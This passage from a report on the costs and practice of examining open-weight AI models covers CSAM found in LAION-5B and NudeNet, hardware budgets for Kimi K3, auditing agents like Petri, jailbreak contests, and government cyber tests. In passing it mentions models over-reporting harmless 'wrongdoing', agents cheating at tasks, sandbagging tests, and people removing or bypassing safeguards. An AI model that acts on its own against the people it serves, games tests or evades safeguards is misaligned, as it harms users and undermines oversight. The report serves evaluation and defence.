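The matches add up to more than 2,236 because some links were on more than one list. The two large lists can account for at most 1,147 of the links, so at least 1,089 matched only Thiel's. If LAION had used only the 16.2 million hashes from the child protection organisations, it would have missed nearly half of what it removed. LAION was using cryptographic hashes, which miss altered copies, and some of Thiel's entries were suspected but unconfirmed images. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many images were not on any list.

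Cleaning a dataset also doesn't change the models that developers have already trained on it. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version trained on part of LAION-5B, and thought that most of the harm came from the models, not the dataset. He was cautious in his report about how much the illegal images had contributed, since a model can combine what it has learned from legal pictures of adults and of children. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre told O'Brien and Hadero that many people had the older model on their own machines and that it couldn't be taken back.

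### NudeNet and the developer who lost his accounts

NudeNet went online in June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a site where researchers share large files, and stayed there for six years. Unlike LAION-5B, it contained the pictures themselves, which its creator had collected from social media, image hosts and pornography sites.

404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that in July 2025 an independent developer named Mark Russo was building an app that detects nudity in pictures without sending them off the user's phone. To test it, he unpacked NudeNet, which he believed was a reputable collection of adult images, into his Google Drive. Google's automatic checks flagged some of the files as child abuse. On 31 July he lost his Google accounts, including 14 years of email and the services that ran his apps.

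Russo appealed the same day and explained where the files had come from, but Google rejected that appeal and a second one. He also reported the dataset to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, which investigated and sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the site took the images down. Google restored his account only after 404 Media asked about the case, and admitted that its review should have recognised he meant no harm.

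In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it had found nearly 680 images it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims it could identify or already knew. The Centre had not searched for abuse images that were new to it, so there may have been more.

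More than 250 academic works had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier (software that sorts images into categories) trained on it. The Centre reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. People who used only the classifier never had the images, so they had no way to notice the problem. But if the 50 are typical, about 65 of the projects worked with the images, and none is known to have reported them.

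Rarity explains this much less well than it explains LAION-5B:

| What a viewer might meet | Share of the dataset | Random images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B: 1,008 confirmed items | 1 in 5.8 million | 17 million |
| NudeNet: 120 images of known victims | 1 in 5,800 | 17,500 |
| NudeNet: 680 known or suspected images | 1 in 1,000 | 3,100 |

A person could look through 3,100 pictures in a day, but most likely hardly anyone did, because researchers usually feed such images straight into a program and look only at its score. Someone who did look may have been unable to judge a person's age, or may have seen something alarming and been afraid to say so. Russo's experience would not reassure them, because he reported the dataset to the proper organisations and still spent months without his accounts.

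Tools that could detect the images already existed. Google's software flagged them soon after they reached its servers, but Google responded by suspending a user, and the dataset was removed only after that user sent a tip. Independent developers and small research groups had no easy way to run such a check before using the files. The Canadian Centre recommends that dataset distributors give users a way to report illegal content, and that university ethics boards ask where a project's images come from.

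### Would closed data be any cleaner?

Thiel could study LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. He told Hendrix that he suspected closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, and that their training data should be open to audit too. Evidence from Amazon supports his suspicion. In 2025 the company scanned billions of images and videos it had gathered from the public web for training. Amazon says it flagged 1,098,047 of them, removed them before training, and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376. The other 99.6% were false alarms, because Amazon had set a very loose threshold for a match.

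Companies other than Amazon sent NCMEC more than 12,000 reports in 2025 about CSAM that they said was in training data. Any developer that collects images from the open web on a large scale should expect to collect some illegal ones.

That doesn't show that closed datasets are worse. Amazon removed what it found before training its models, which LAION's users mostly could not do. But outsiders have to take the company's word for the result, and the public misunderstood its reports for months. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the press took 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 to be about AI-generated images, when none of them were. The form that companies send to NCMEC had a single box for anything involving generative AI, and Amazon had ticked it without explaining what it had found.

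In January 2026, Bloomberg revealed that the images were matches in training data (carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, 2026). NCMEC told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports were useless to investigators because they didn't give the source of the images. Amazon has since supplied the addresses of the confirmed images. In the same story, OpenAI and Google said they had also found and reported potential CSAM in training data, Anthropic said it had reported none, and Meta would not say whether it had found any. Nobody outside these companies can check how thoroughly they searched.

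Although Thiel had found illegal images by auditing a public dataset, he told O'Brien and Hadero that a scrape of the entire internet "should have been confined to a research operation, if anything", and that nobody should have released it openly without much more rigorous checks. His position is consistent, because an auditor with access to LAION-5B could have found the same 1,008 items without LAION distributing the links to the public.

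That alternative depends on somebody appointing the auditor. In 2022 LAION had not asked a child protection organisation to check its data, and Thiel thinks that doing so would have let it filter out every known image while assembling the dataset. If LAION had kept the data private and still not asked, the images would have stayed in it and Champandard would have had no captions to find. For known images, a check against hash lists before release would have been better than years of public access, but public access exposed LAION's failure to make that check.

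## What does it cost to examine a model?

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but running the full model at home takes several hundred thousand dollars' worth of hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *release*, whether a developer has made something available, from *access*, whether people have the practical means to use it. It divides access into three parts, each of which matches something an examiner needs.

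*Resourcing* is whether the examiner can obtain and pay for the hardware, storage and electricity. *Technical usability* is whether the examiner can get the model working and do what the test requires, which depends on the software, documentation, licence and the examiner's own skill. *Utility* is whether the working model suits the question. For example, the downloadable version of Alibaba's largest model handles only text, so an examiner can't use it to find out how the model describes photographs.

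Money solves only part of this. A laboratory with plenty of computers may have nobody who can judge an answer in Thai.

### Running Kimi K3

Large models run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. For a usable speed, the weights have to fit in the GPUs' own memory, so a budget starts with this sum:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight × 1.2

The extra 20%, a rule of thumb from Solaiman and colleagues, covers the working space the model needs, including a cache of values for the text it has already processed. The number of bytes per weight depends on the precision at which the developer stores the weights. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, an 8-bit weight takes one, and a 4-bit weight takes half a byte and can have only 16 different values.

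Kimi K3 uses only some of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, which saves calculation but not memory, because the next token may need others. Nvidia's H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, which gives these figures:

| Precision | Memory needed | H200s needed | Servers of eight | Price to buy | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.68 TB | 12 | 2 | $600,000–660,000 | $110 |
| 8 bits | 3.36 TB | 24 | 3 | $900,000–990,000 | $165 |
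| 16 bits | 6.72 TB | 48 | 6 | $1.8–2.0 million | $330 |

The purchase prices assume $300,000 to $330,000 for a server with eight H200s, the mid-2026 range in Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026). The rents assume $6.88 per GPU-hour, the rate in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), from 28 November. Both columns count whole servers because many providers sell and rent these GPUs by the server.

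Only the first row matters for anyone who just wants to run K3. Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, and no 16-bit version exists, according to Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs. The download is 1.56 terabytes, rather than the 1.4 used in the table, because Moonshot kept some parts of the model at 16 bits. With 20% added, it needs 14 GPUs, which still means two servers.

A user's report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page confirms that 16 H200s are enough to run K3. The model generated 16.8 tokens a second when it answered one request at a time, and 147 a second in total when it answered 54 at once. Suppose an examiner wants 4,200 replies of 1,000 tokens each, matching the number of replies Bugaud collected from five smaller models. The job would take about eight hours and cost $870 in rent at the faster rate, or 69 hours and $7,600 at the slower one.

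Newer GPUs can make this cheaper. A single machine with eight Nvidia B300s can hold all of K3, and Runpod rents one for $71.92 an hour. Downloading the weights and starting the model takes about an hour, so the examiner spends about $72 before asking the first question.

The price of renting chips has been rising. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, raised its usual rate for eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in January 2026. By August, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed $47.76. A grant budgeted at the 2025 rate would now buy about a quarter fewer hours. Prices also depend on where the examiner lives. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that dealers in China, where US rules restrict sales of the B300, ask up to $3.4 million for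 a server, five to six times the US price.

Buying two H200 servers costs as much as renting them continuously for about eight months, before electricity and maintenance. Most examinations are much shorter than that, so renting makes more sense unless a group plans a long series of them.

K3's 4-bit format lets it run on two servers instead of the six it would need at 16 bits. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 GPUs at 8 bits, or 12 at its original 16 bits with room for the longest inputs. The GPUs alone cost about $200,000 for eight or $300,000 for 12. K3 has seven times as many weights, but its files are only about twice the size of Llama's 16-bit files, and its hardware costs roughly twice as much.

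### Why retraining and recording cost more

Running a model requires holding little more than the weights and the cache in memory. Fine-tuning all the weights requires holding the size and direction of each weight's next adjustment, and usually running averages of past adjustments, which keep the process steady. The computer also has to store many of the intermediate values from each calculation, because it works backwards through them to find which weights contributed to an error.

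Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, four times as much as its 16-bit weights take up, or about eight bytes per weight. At the same rate, K3 would need 22.4 terabytes, which would take 20 servers and about $1,100 an hour in total rent. This estimate is rough because the two models have different designs. K3's 4-bit format doesn't help much, because training needs a more precise copy of the weights. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so a small adjustment usually disappears in rounding.

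Training only an adapter is much cheaper than full fine-tuning because the original weights stay fixed. Solaiman and colleagues note that such shortcuts can also perform worse, so if an examiner tries one and fails to make a model do something, the method may be at fault rather than the model being incapable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider tests of modified models necessary for judging the real risks of open weights, which means an examiner who can afford only to run the model can't measure those risks.

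Saving a model's internal activity can take a lot of storage. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each outputs 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 4.1 megabytes per token. Saving all the numbers for 4,200 replies of 1,000 tokens would take 17 terabytes, while the text of the replies would fit in about 17 megabytes. Examiners therefore usually save the numbers from only a few layers or tokens, and may miss something in the rest. They may also have to use slower software, because programs designed to serve many users discard most of these numbers as soon as the model has used them.

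### What the tests cost

Testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, is a separate expense. Every step requires at least one call to the model, and a single task can take dozens. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine tests of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. It compared nine models and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Using hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours.

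Some tests cost far more than the average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one run of GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, can cost $2,829 on a leading model before discounts for reused text. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, at several hundred dollars, and one run of a version with images at over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models.

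| What the money bought | Bill |
|---|---|
| 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine tests | About $40,000 |
| A comparison of different agent configurations | $22,000 |
| 1,800 attempts at simulated robot tasks with six models | $4,936 |
| One pass through GAIA with one leading model | Up to $2,829 |
| One pass through SWE-bench Verified with one model | Several hundred dollars |

The robot tasks come from *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for the physical world that reports about 99,000 calls to the models.

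One run through a benchmark is rarely enough, because agents' results vary between runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that each agent attempts every task five times in Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal. Five runs through GAIA at the highest price would cost over $14,000 for a single model.

Much of the cost depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls what information it receives at each step. In the $22,000 comparison, the most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. The scaffold can also change the result. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports on its website that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, with a different scaffold than with the team's own. The score improved further after the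 team corrected some grading errors by hand, and they declared the test solved. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have underestimated the model, even though specialists with a large budget had run the test.

The Princeton team has since paused adding new models. A one-off grant can pay for a good comparison, but keeping it up to date requires continued funding.

Examiners can save money by running fewer tasks or ending some early. *EarlyEval* describes software that monitors an agent, predicts whether it will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction is certain enough. Stopping early preserved the agents' success rates and rankings. The method is sensible for choosing between two products, but it is a poor way to look for rare misconduct, which may occur in the part of the run that is skipped.

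### Skills and time

Suppose a Norwegian hospital wants to know whether K3 gives safe advice about medicines. It needs an engineer to run the model, a statistician to decide how many times to ask each question, a pharmacist to recognise a dangerous dose, and a Norwegian speaker to write questions as patients would ask them. One person may fill two of these roles, but hardly anyone could fill all four.

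Getting a model to run can take considerable engineering skill. The user who ran K3 on 16 H200s first tried another serving program, vLLM. It loaded 130 gigabytes of weights onto each GPU, when dividing the weights evenly should have required about 98. Doubling the number of GPUs reduced this only to 127. The user concluded that the program was copying a large part of the model onto every GPU instead of dividing it, and switched to a program that worked. Two further faults came from the machines' network settings and from 16 processes writing to the same folder. Someone less skilled might have paid for more hardware in the belief that K3 needed it.

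The languages a model supports affect both how useful it is and what staff are needed to examine it. Llama 3.1's documentation lists eight languages and DeepSeek v3's lists about 70, according to Solaiman and colleagues. To confirm that a model works well in a listed language, an examiner needs help from someone who reads that language.

The work also takes time. The team in the UK sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on its five models, or six weeks of full-time work for one person. If one person spent that long on K3 with 16 H200s running throughout, the rent would be about $26,000. Switching the machines off between experiments saves money, but each restart adds a delay, which was 13 minutes on the user's 16 GPUs with the weights already stored nearby.

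### Four ways to spend less

The cheapest option is to examine a smaller model. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits needs about 19 gigabytes of memory, which one GPU can easily hold. A compressed version fits on a good laptop. DeepSeek has published models of about this size that it trained to imitate its much larger R1.

A small model is a good place to develop a method, but it may not have the same flaws as a large one. It may be incapable of a deception that the larger model could carry out, or it may make mistakes that the larger model doesn't. Even a small model trained to imitate the large one won't necessarily have the same flaws. Testing several sizes from one family helps. If a flaw becomes more common as the models get larger, there is some reason to expect it in the largest one, but someone still has to test that model to confirm it.

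A second option is to compress the large model further. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* describes a community-made copy of K3 at about 2.5 bits per weight. By the earlier calculation, this copy needs about 1.05 terabytes. It would just fit on one server of eight H200s, which would halve the rent to $55 an hour.

Compression changes the model, however. *Right On Q* (2026) measured the loss in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, using nine tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions:

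| Version of the model | Average score | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 67.6 | 90.6 | 41.9 |
| 3 bits, widely used method | 16.1 | 53.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 bits, the paper's method | 60.8 | 87.6 | 32.6 |
| 2 bits, the paper's method | 45.2 | 79.1 | 10.4 |

At 2 bits, the model kept most of its ability in school mathematics but lost three quarters of its score on competition problems. Someone who tested only the easier subject would have missed most of the damage. Larger models usually tolerate compression better, so K3 may lose less, but these figures don't show how much less. An examiner can use a compressed copy to look for possible flaws, but has to confirm them on the original, and can't conclude that the original lacks an ability because the copy does.

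Commercial hosting avoids the hardware bill. A company runs the model for many customers and charges for the text they use. In early 2025, four leading models cost between $1.10 and $30 per million tokens of output, according to Solaiman and colleagues. At those prices, 4.2 million tokens of replies would cost between $5 and $126, compared with at least $870 on the rented H200s. Renting hardware isn't necessarily cheaper, even for heavy use. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) describes a company that paid $13,200 a month for four GPUs and still couldn't beat DeepSeek's own list price.

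In return, an examiner who uses a hosted service usually gets only the model's outputs. Runpod's shared K3 service, for example, doesn't allow fine-tuning or control over the software that runs the model, whereas its rented machines allow both. The examiner also loses the fixed copy of the model that made open weights attractive. A reasonable compromise is to ask thousands of questions through a host, then rent a machine for a day to repeat those that got worrying answers on the published weights and examine the model's internals.

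The fourth option is to share a copy. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston and funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models loaded on shared GPUs. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with the NNsight software library. The experiment might save the values in layer 40, or replace them with others and record how the answer changes. NDIF inserts those steps into the model's calculation and sends back only the results the researcher asked for. Many people can therefore use the same copy without downloading terabytes of weights.

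NDIF gives users much deeper access than commercial hosting at little or no cost. But researchers can study only the models NDIF has chosen to load, and they must share its capacity. Retraining a whole model requires a separate copy, which would eliminate most of the savings. Researchers using a shared facility also depend on its operator, who can refuse an experiment or close the facility when its grant runs out. With their own copy of a model, they wouldn't need an account or an operator's permission.

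### How far AI agents can replace skilled people

AI agents already do some of the engineering. The user who ran K3 said the two scripts that start it were "generated", presumably by an AI model. Agents can also conduct much of an audit. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is designed for examiners who have an idea for a test but don't have weeks to build it.

The examiner describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a company's assistant finding evidence of fraud in the company's files. As in SimpleAudit, one model (the auditor) plays the user and another (the judge) grades the conversation. The auditor also makes up the results of any tools the model under test tries to use, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The judge scores behaviours such as deception and flattery, so the examiner can read the worst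 cases first. Anthropic's first trial used 111 such descriptions to test 14 models.

Petri automates much of the work of building test environments, writing varied conversations and reading thousands of pages. The examiner still has to decide what is worth testing and recognise a bad result. In Anthropic's trial, some models tried to report supposed wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. A person has to read such a transcript to see that the model was reacting more to the tone of the story than to any harm.

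Auditing agents can also investigate poorly, as one did in the AuditBench experiments when it neglected its best tools. More capable models are usually closed and cost more to use. An examiner who relies on one also depends on its developer, which may have made the model being tested.

The judge's errors are harder to notice than the auditor's, because nobody reads most of the transcripts. One way to check the judge is to run the tool on models with a known difference, as Gautam and colleagues did with copies altered to stop refusing requests. If the judge can't distinguish the copies from the originals, its other scores deserve little trust. Another way is to use a second judge, though both may make the same mistakes.

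The best check is for people to grade a sample without seeing the judge's scores, but this takes a lot of reading when failures are rare. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 5,000 conversations. An expert can read those 50 in a few days and remove the false alarms, but finding failures the judge missed means reading conversations it passed. If the expert reads 300 of these at random and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of missed failures is probably below 1%, by the same reasoning that gave the odds of finding an illegal image by chance. But 1% of the remaining conversations is nearly 50, so the judge could have missed as many failures as it flagged. To lower that limit to five, the expert would have to read about 3,000 conversations, which is most of the reading the judge was supposed to save.

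## Who examines open models, and what goes unexamined?

Nobody assigns examiners to open models. People examine a model because they want to use it, because they can publish a paper about it, or because their employer considers it a threat. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosts almost two million models. People's choices concentrate attention on a few of them.

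### Hobbyists

Many enthusiasts meet on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum, from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read 134 much-discussed posts and 2,270 comments.

The members disagreed about what "open" means. Some wanted everything needed to rebuild a model, including its training data. Others accepted any release that let them do something useful. Members ran models locally to keep their data private, to experiment, and to have a model that no company could change or withdraw. Some also wanted to get around refusals they saw as censorship. Members shared datasets, tests and software for running models.

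These motives make the forum a good place to learn that a model is slow, unreliable or worse than its developer says. They give members less reason to check whether a model treats job applicants fairly. A member who finds that a model's safeguards are easy to remove may even consider this an advantage and share the method.

Members also said that closed models were better in languages other than English. People who need another language may therefore choose a closed model, which leaves fewer users to notice an open model's mistakes in that language.

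Lee and colleagues asked why people use open models and how they solve problems together, so their study can't show how many flaws forum users find. Its sample also favours busy discussions, and at least half of the 5,647 people in the sampled threads commented there only once.

Enthusiasts' attention doesn't last long. Linåker and colleagues cite research that describes Hugging Face users as "nomadic" because they gather around a new model and soon leave for the next one. The same research found that people who maintain models there mostly try to improve performance, whereas maintainers of ordinary software spend more time fixing bugs. People discover some of a model's abilities only months after release, when many of its keenest users have moved on.

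### Universities, nonprofits and the press

University researchers did much of the work described in the earlier sections, such as tracing reworded test questions in Olmo 3's data. They need publishable results, so they tend to favour developing new methods over running a known test on an obscure model. But they can also apply standards that no company would pay for. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, on a University of Toronto website, scores models against standards drawn from the EU's AI Act and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scores 70 out of 100, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash scores 67.

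Nonprofit laboratories often test whether a model will help someone do serious harm. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a leaderboard meant to replace developers' claims about their safeguards with a measure anyone can check. Another nonprofit, SaferAI, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could have harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. This is a good result for Claude's safeguards, but SaferAI learned less about what Claude can do.

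Some of these laboratories get money from people who work for AI developers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* says that the nonprofit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These donations had no conditions attached, and none came from the companies themselves. Still, more than a third of its revenue came from people with a stake in two companies that compete with the makers of open models.

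Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that ties of this kind have captured much of the field. He also points out that evaluators may soften a report because they want the developer to invite them back. Publishing the weights removes this pressure, since the evaluator already has a copy, but it doesn't address the donations.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades whole companies instead of models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the institute's summer index gave F grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, because the businesses that use them can add the controls their own setting requires. Businesses can add controls later, but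 Mistral can still test its models before release and publish the results.

Journalists mostly make other people's findings harder to ignore. Google restored Mark Russo's account only after 404 Media asked about it, and The Atlantic turned the Books3 files into a search tool that authors could use. General coverage, such as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, relays researchers' concerns to people who don't read technical reports.

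### Security firms and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests both open and closed models. It publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 78 reports on individual models and 17 benchmarks in early December 2026. The benchmarks cover nine areas of risk, from chemical weapons to bias. The benchmark that measures how often attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeed has results for 54 models, but the one that measures how often an AI agent cheats at ordinary tasks has results for only 20.

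Whitehead (2026) reported on 2 December, in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, that open-weight models did worst on a new tracker, apparently this one. Part of the gap may come from filters that companies run alongside their closed models. People who download an open model don't get such a filter unless they add one, so the comparison is still relevant to them.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders can reuse the published results but can't rerun the tests. The site's list of changes mentions a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to be evaluating some of its own work.

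Gray Swan finds new attacks by holding public contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for people who get past the safeguards of leading companies' models. In a contest that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and roughly three quarters of the contestants never succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

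Contestants don't know which model they are attacking, so they can't choose the most famous one. Prizes also partly solve the free-rider problem that left OpenSSL without reviewers, but only for models that Gray Swan includes. The tracker's four newest reports all cover closed models from Google and OpenAI.

### Governments that test foreign models

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. Once a company has published a model's weights, CAISI can run its tests without asking for permission. Its evaluations since 2025 include these:

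| Model | When tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | 2025 | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at the time of its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Most capable Chinese model tested until then, but about eight months behind the US leaders |
| GLM-5.2 | Mid-2026 | Most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June |
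| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, but well behind the US leaders |

The eight-month estimate comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The centre now appears as CAISSI on NIST's list of publications, where the newest foreign model is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026.

CAISI examined Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. So they had to test a hosted version, and the hosting setup limited which tests they ran. They mention no agreement with Moonshot in the report.

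In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. The strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

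K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers' help. The results are therefore a fair comparison of ability, but they don't show how the public versions of the American models would have responded to the same requests.

Governments choose what to test according to their own interests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned of possible risks to US national security. UK AISI wants to know how far open models lag closed ones because the delay gives defenders time to prepare. It found GLM-5.2 about four months behind closed models on a set of 70 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

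CAISI, an American agency, is hardly neutral when it compares Chinese models with American ones. Because the weights are published, a researcher in Beijing or Nairobi can check its work by running the public browser test on the same model. The agency's choice of subjects is harder to correct. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but a housing office couldn't learn from any of these tests whether the model treats applicants equally.

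### Who controls an evaluation

People can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of control. *Design authority* is control over what an evaluation tests and how. At its fullest, it includes deciding what counts as harm, how to score the answers and how to analyse the results. In a weaker form, people contribute tasks, data or languages within rules someone else has set. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computing power, data, funding and access to models that the evaluation needs.

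A search for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025 found 12 with enough public documentation to study. Three researchers classified each project separately, then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

| Project | What it examined | Who had design authority | Who had infrastructure authority | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | African team | African team | High |
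| SAfriSenti, South Africa | Emotional tone of tweets in five languages | African team | African team | High |
| Lelapa AI, South Africa | Its own small language model | African team | Shared | Partial |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | African team | Outsiders | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 kinds of task across 64 languages | African team | Outsiders | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three tests translated into 17 languages | African team | Outsiders | Partial |
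| Qhala, Kenya | Critique of OpenAI's HealthBench | African team | None needed | Critique only |
| Rwandan review | Studies of AI in African universities | African team | None needed | Analysis only |
| Joint test of AI agents | Kenya's part in testing fraud, data leaks and hacking | Shared | Outsiders | Minimal |
| Joint multilingual test | Kenya's part in testing safety in ten languages | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |
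| Georgia Tech and Google | Medical models and African herbal remedies | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Barcelona | Software that reads scans of unborn babies | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |

Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti reached high independence, meaning they controlled the design, testing and publication, and only their resources limited them. Neither needed much hardware. Sunbird used about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $140 at the rental price in the previous section. The SAfriSenti team had no outside funding. It used university computers and paid cloud services, and volunteers labeled its tweets.

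Both teams trained or adapted the models they tested. The Uhura team instead examined commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using free credits from OpenAI, and could see only inputs and outputs. IrokoBench needed five separate short-term sources of support. None of the access programmes these projects used renews automatically, and the commercial ones don't publish their rules on what researchers may publish.

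Limited computing power is not the only obstacle to examining open models. The Barcelona study ran on a single ordinary graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, and ten of the co-authors worked at African institutions, but the paper credits those ten only with collecting images.

Adan and colleagues caution that the link between infrastructure authority and independence is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They think the cases add one finding, that design authority alone never raised independence above partial. But their scoring rules guarantee that result too, because a project that controls its design but relies on resources a provider can withdraw always scores "partial".

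The rules also count a charity's grant as the evaluator's own resource, but a company's credits as only partly the evaluator's. Sunbird depended on a Hewlett Foundation grant, so it might have scored lower under a stricter rule. The study is therefore better evidence of how rarely African teams in this sample held both kinds of authority than of what makes evaluators independent.

### Three international tests

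To see whether the pattern was peculiar to Africa, Adan and colleagues also studied three joint tests by the international network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are state bodies. The tests took place in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The published reports give the ten members these roles:

| Institute | Tests with a recorded role | Tests it led or co-led | Tests in which it ran models |
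|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea and the EU (each) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In every test, the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's contribution grew over time. In the second test, its staff judged answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, which concerned AI agents, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks on its own system, and the reports show no model runs by Kenya. Like Kenya, three other institutes made major contributions to the design of the third test without leading it, and all three ran models.

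National wealth can't fully explain this, because Canada had no recorded model runs either. The reports also don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models, or whether they ran some that no one mentioned.

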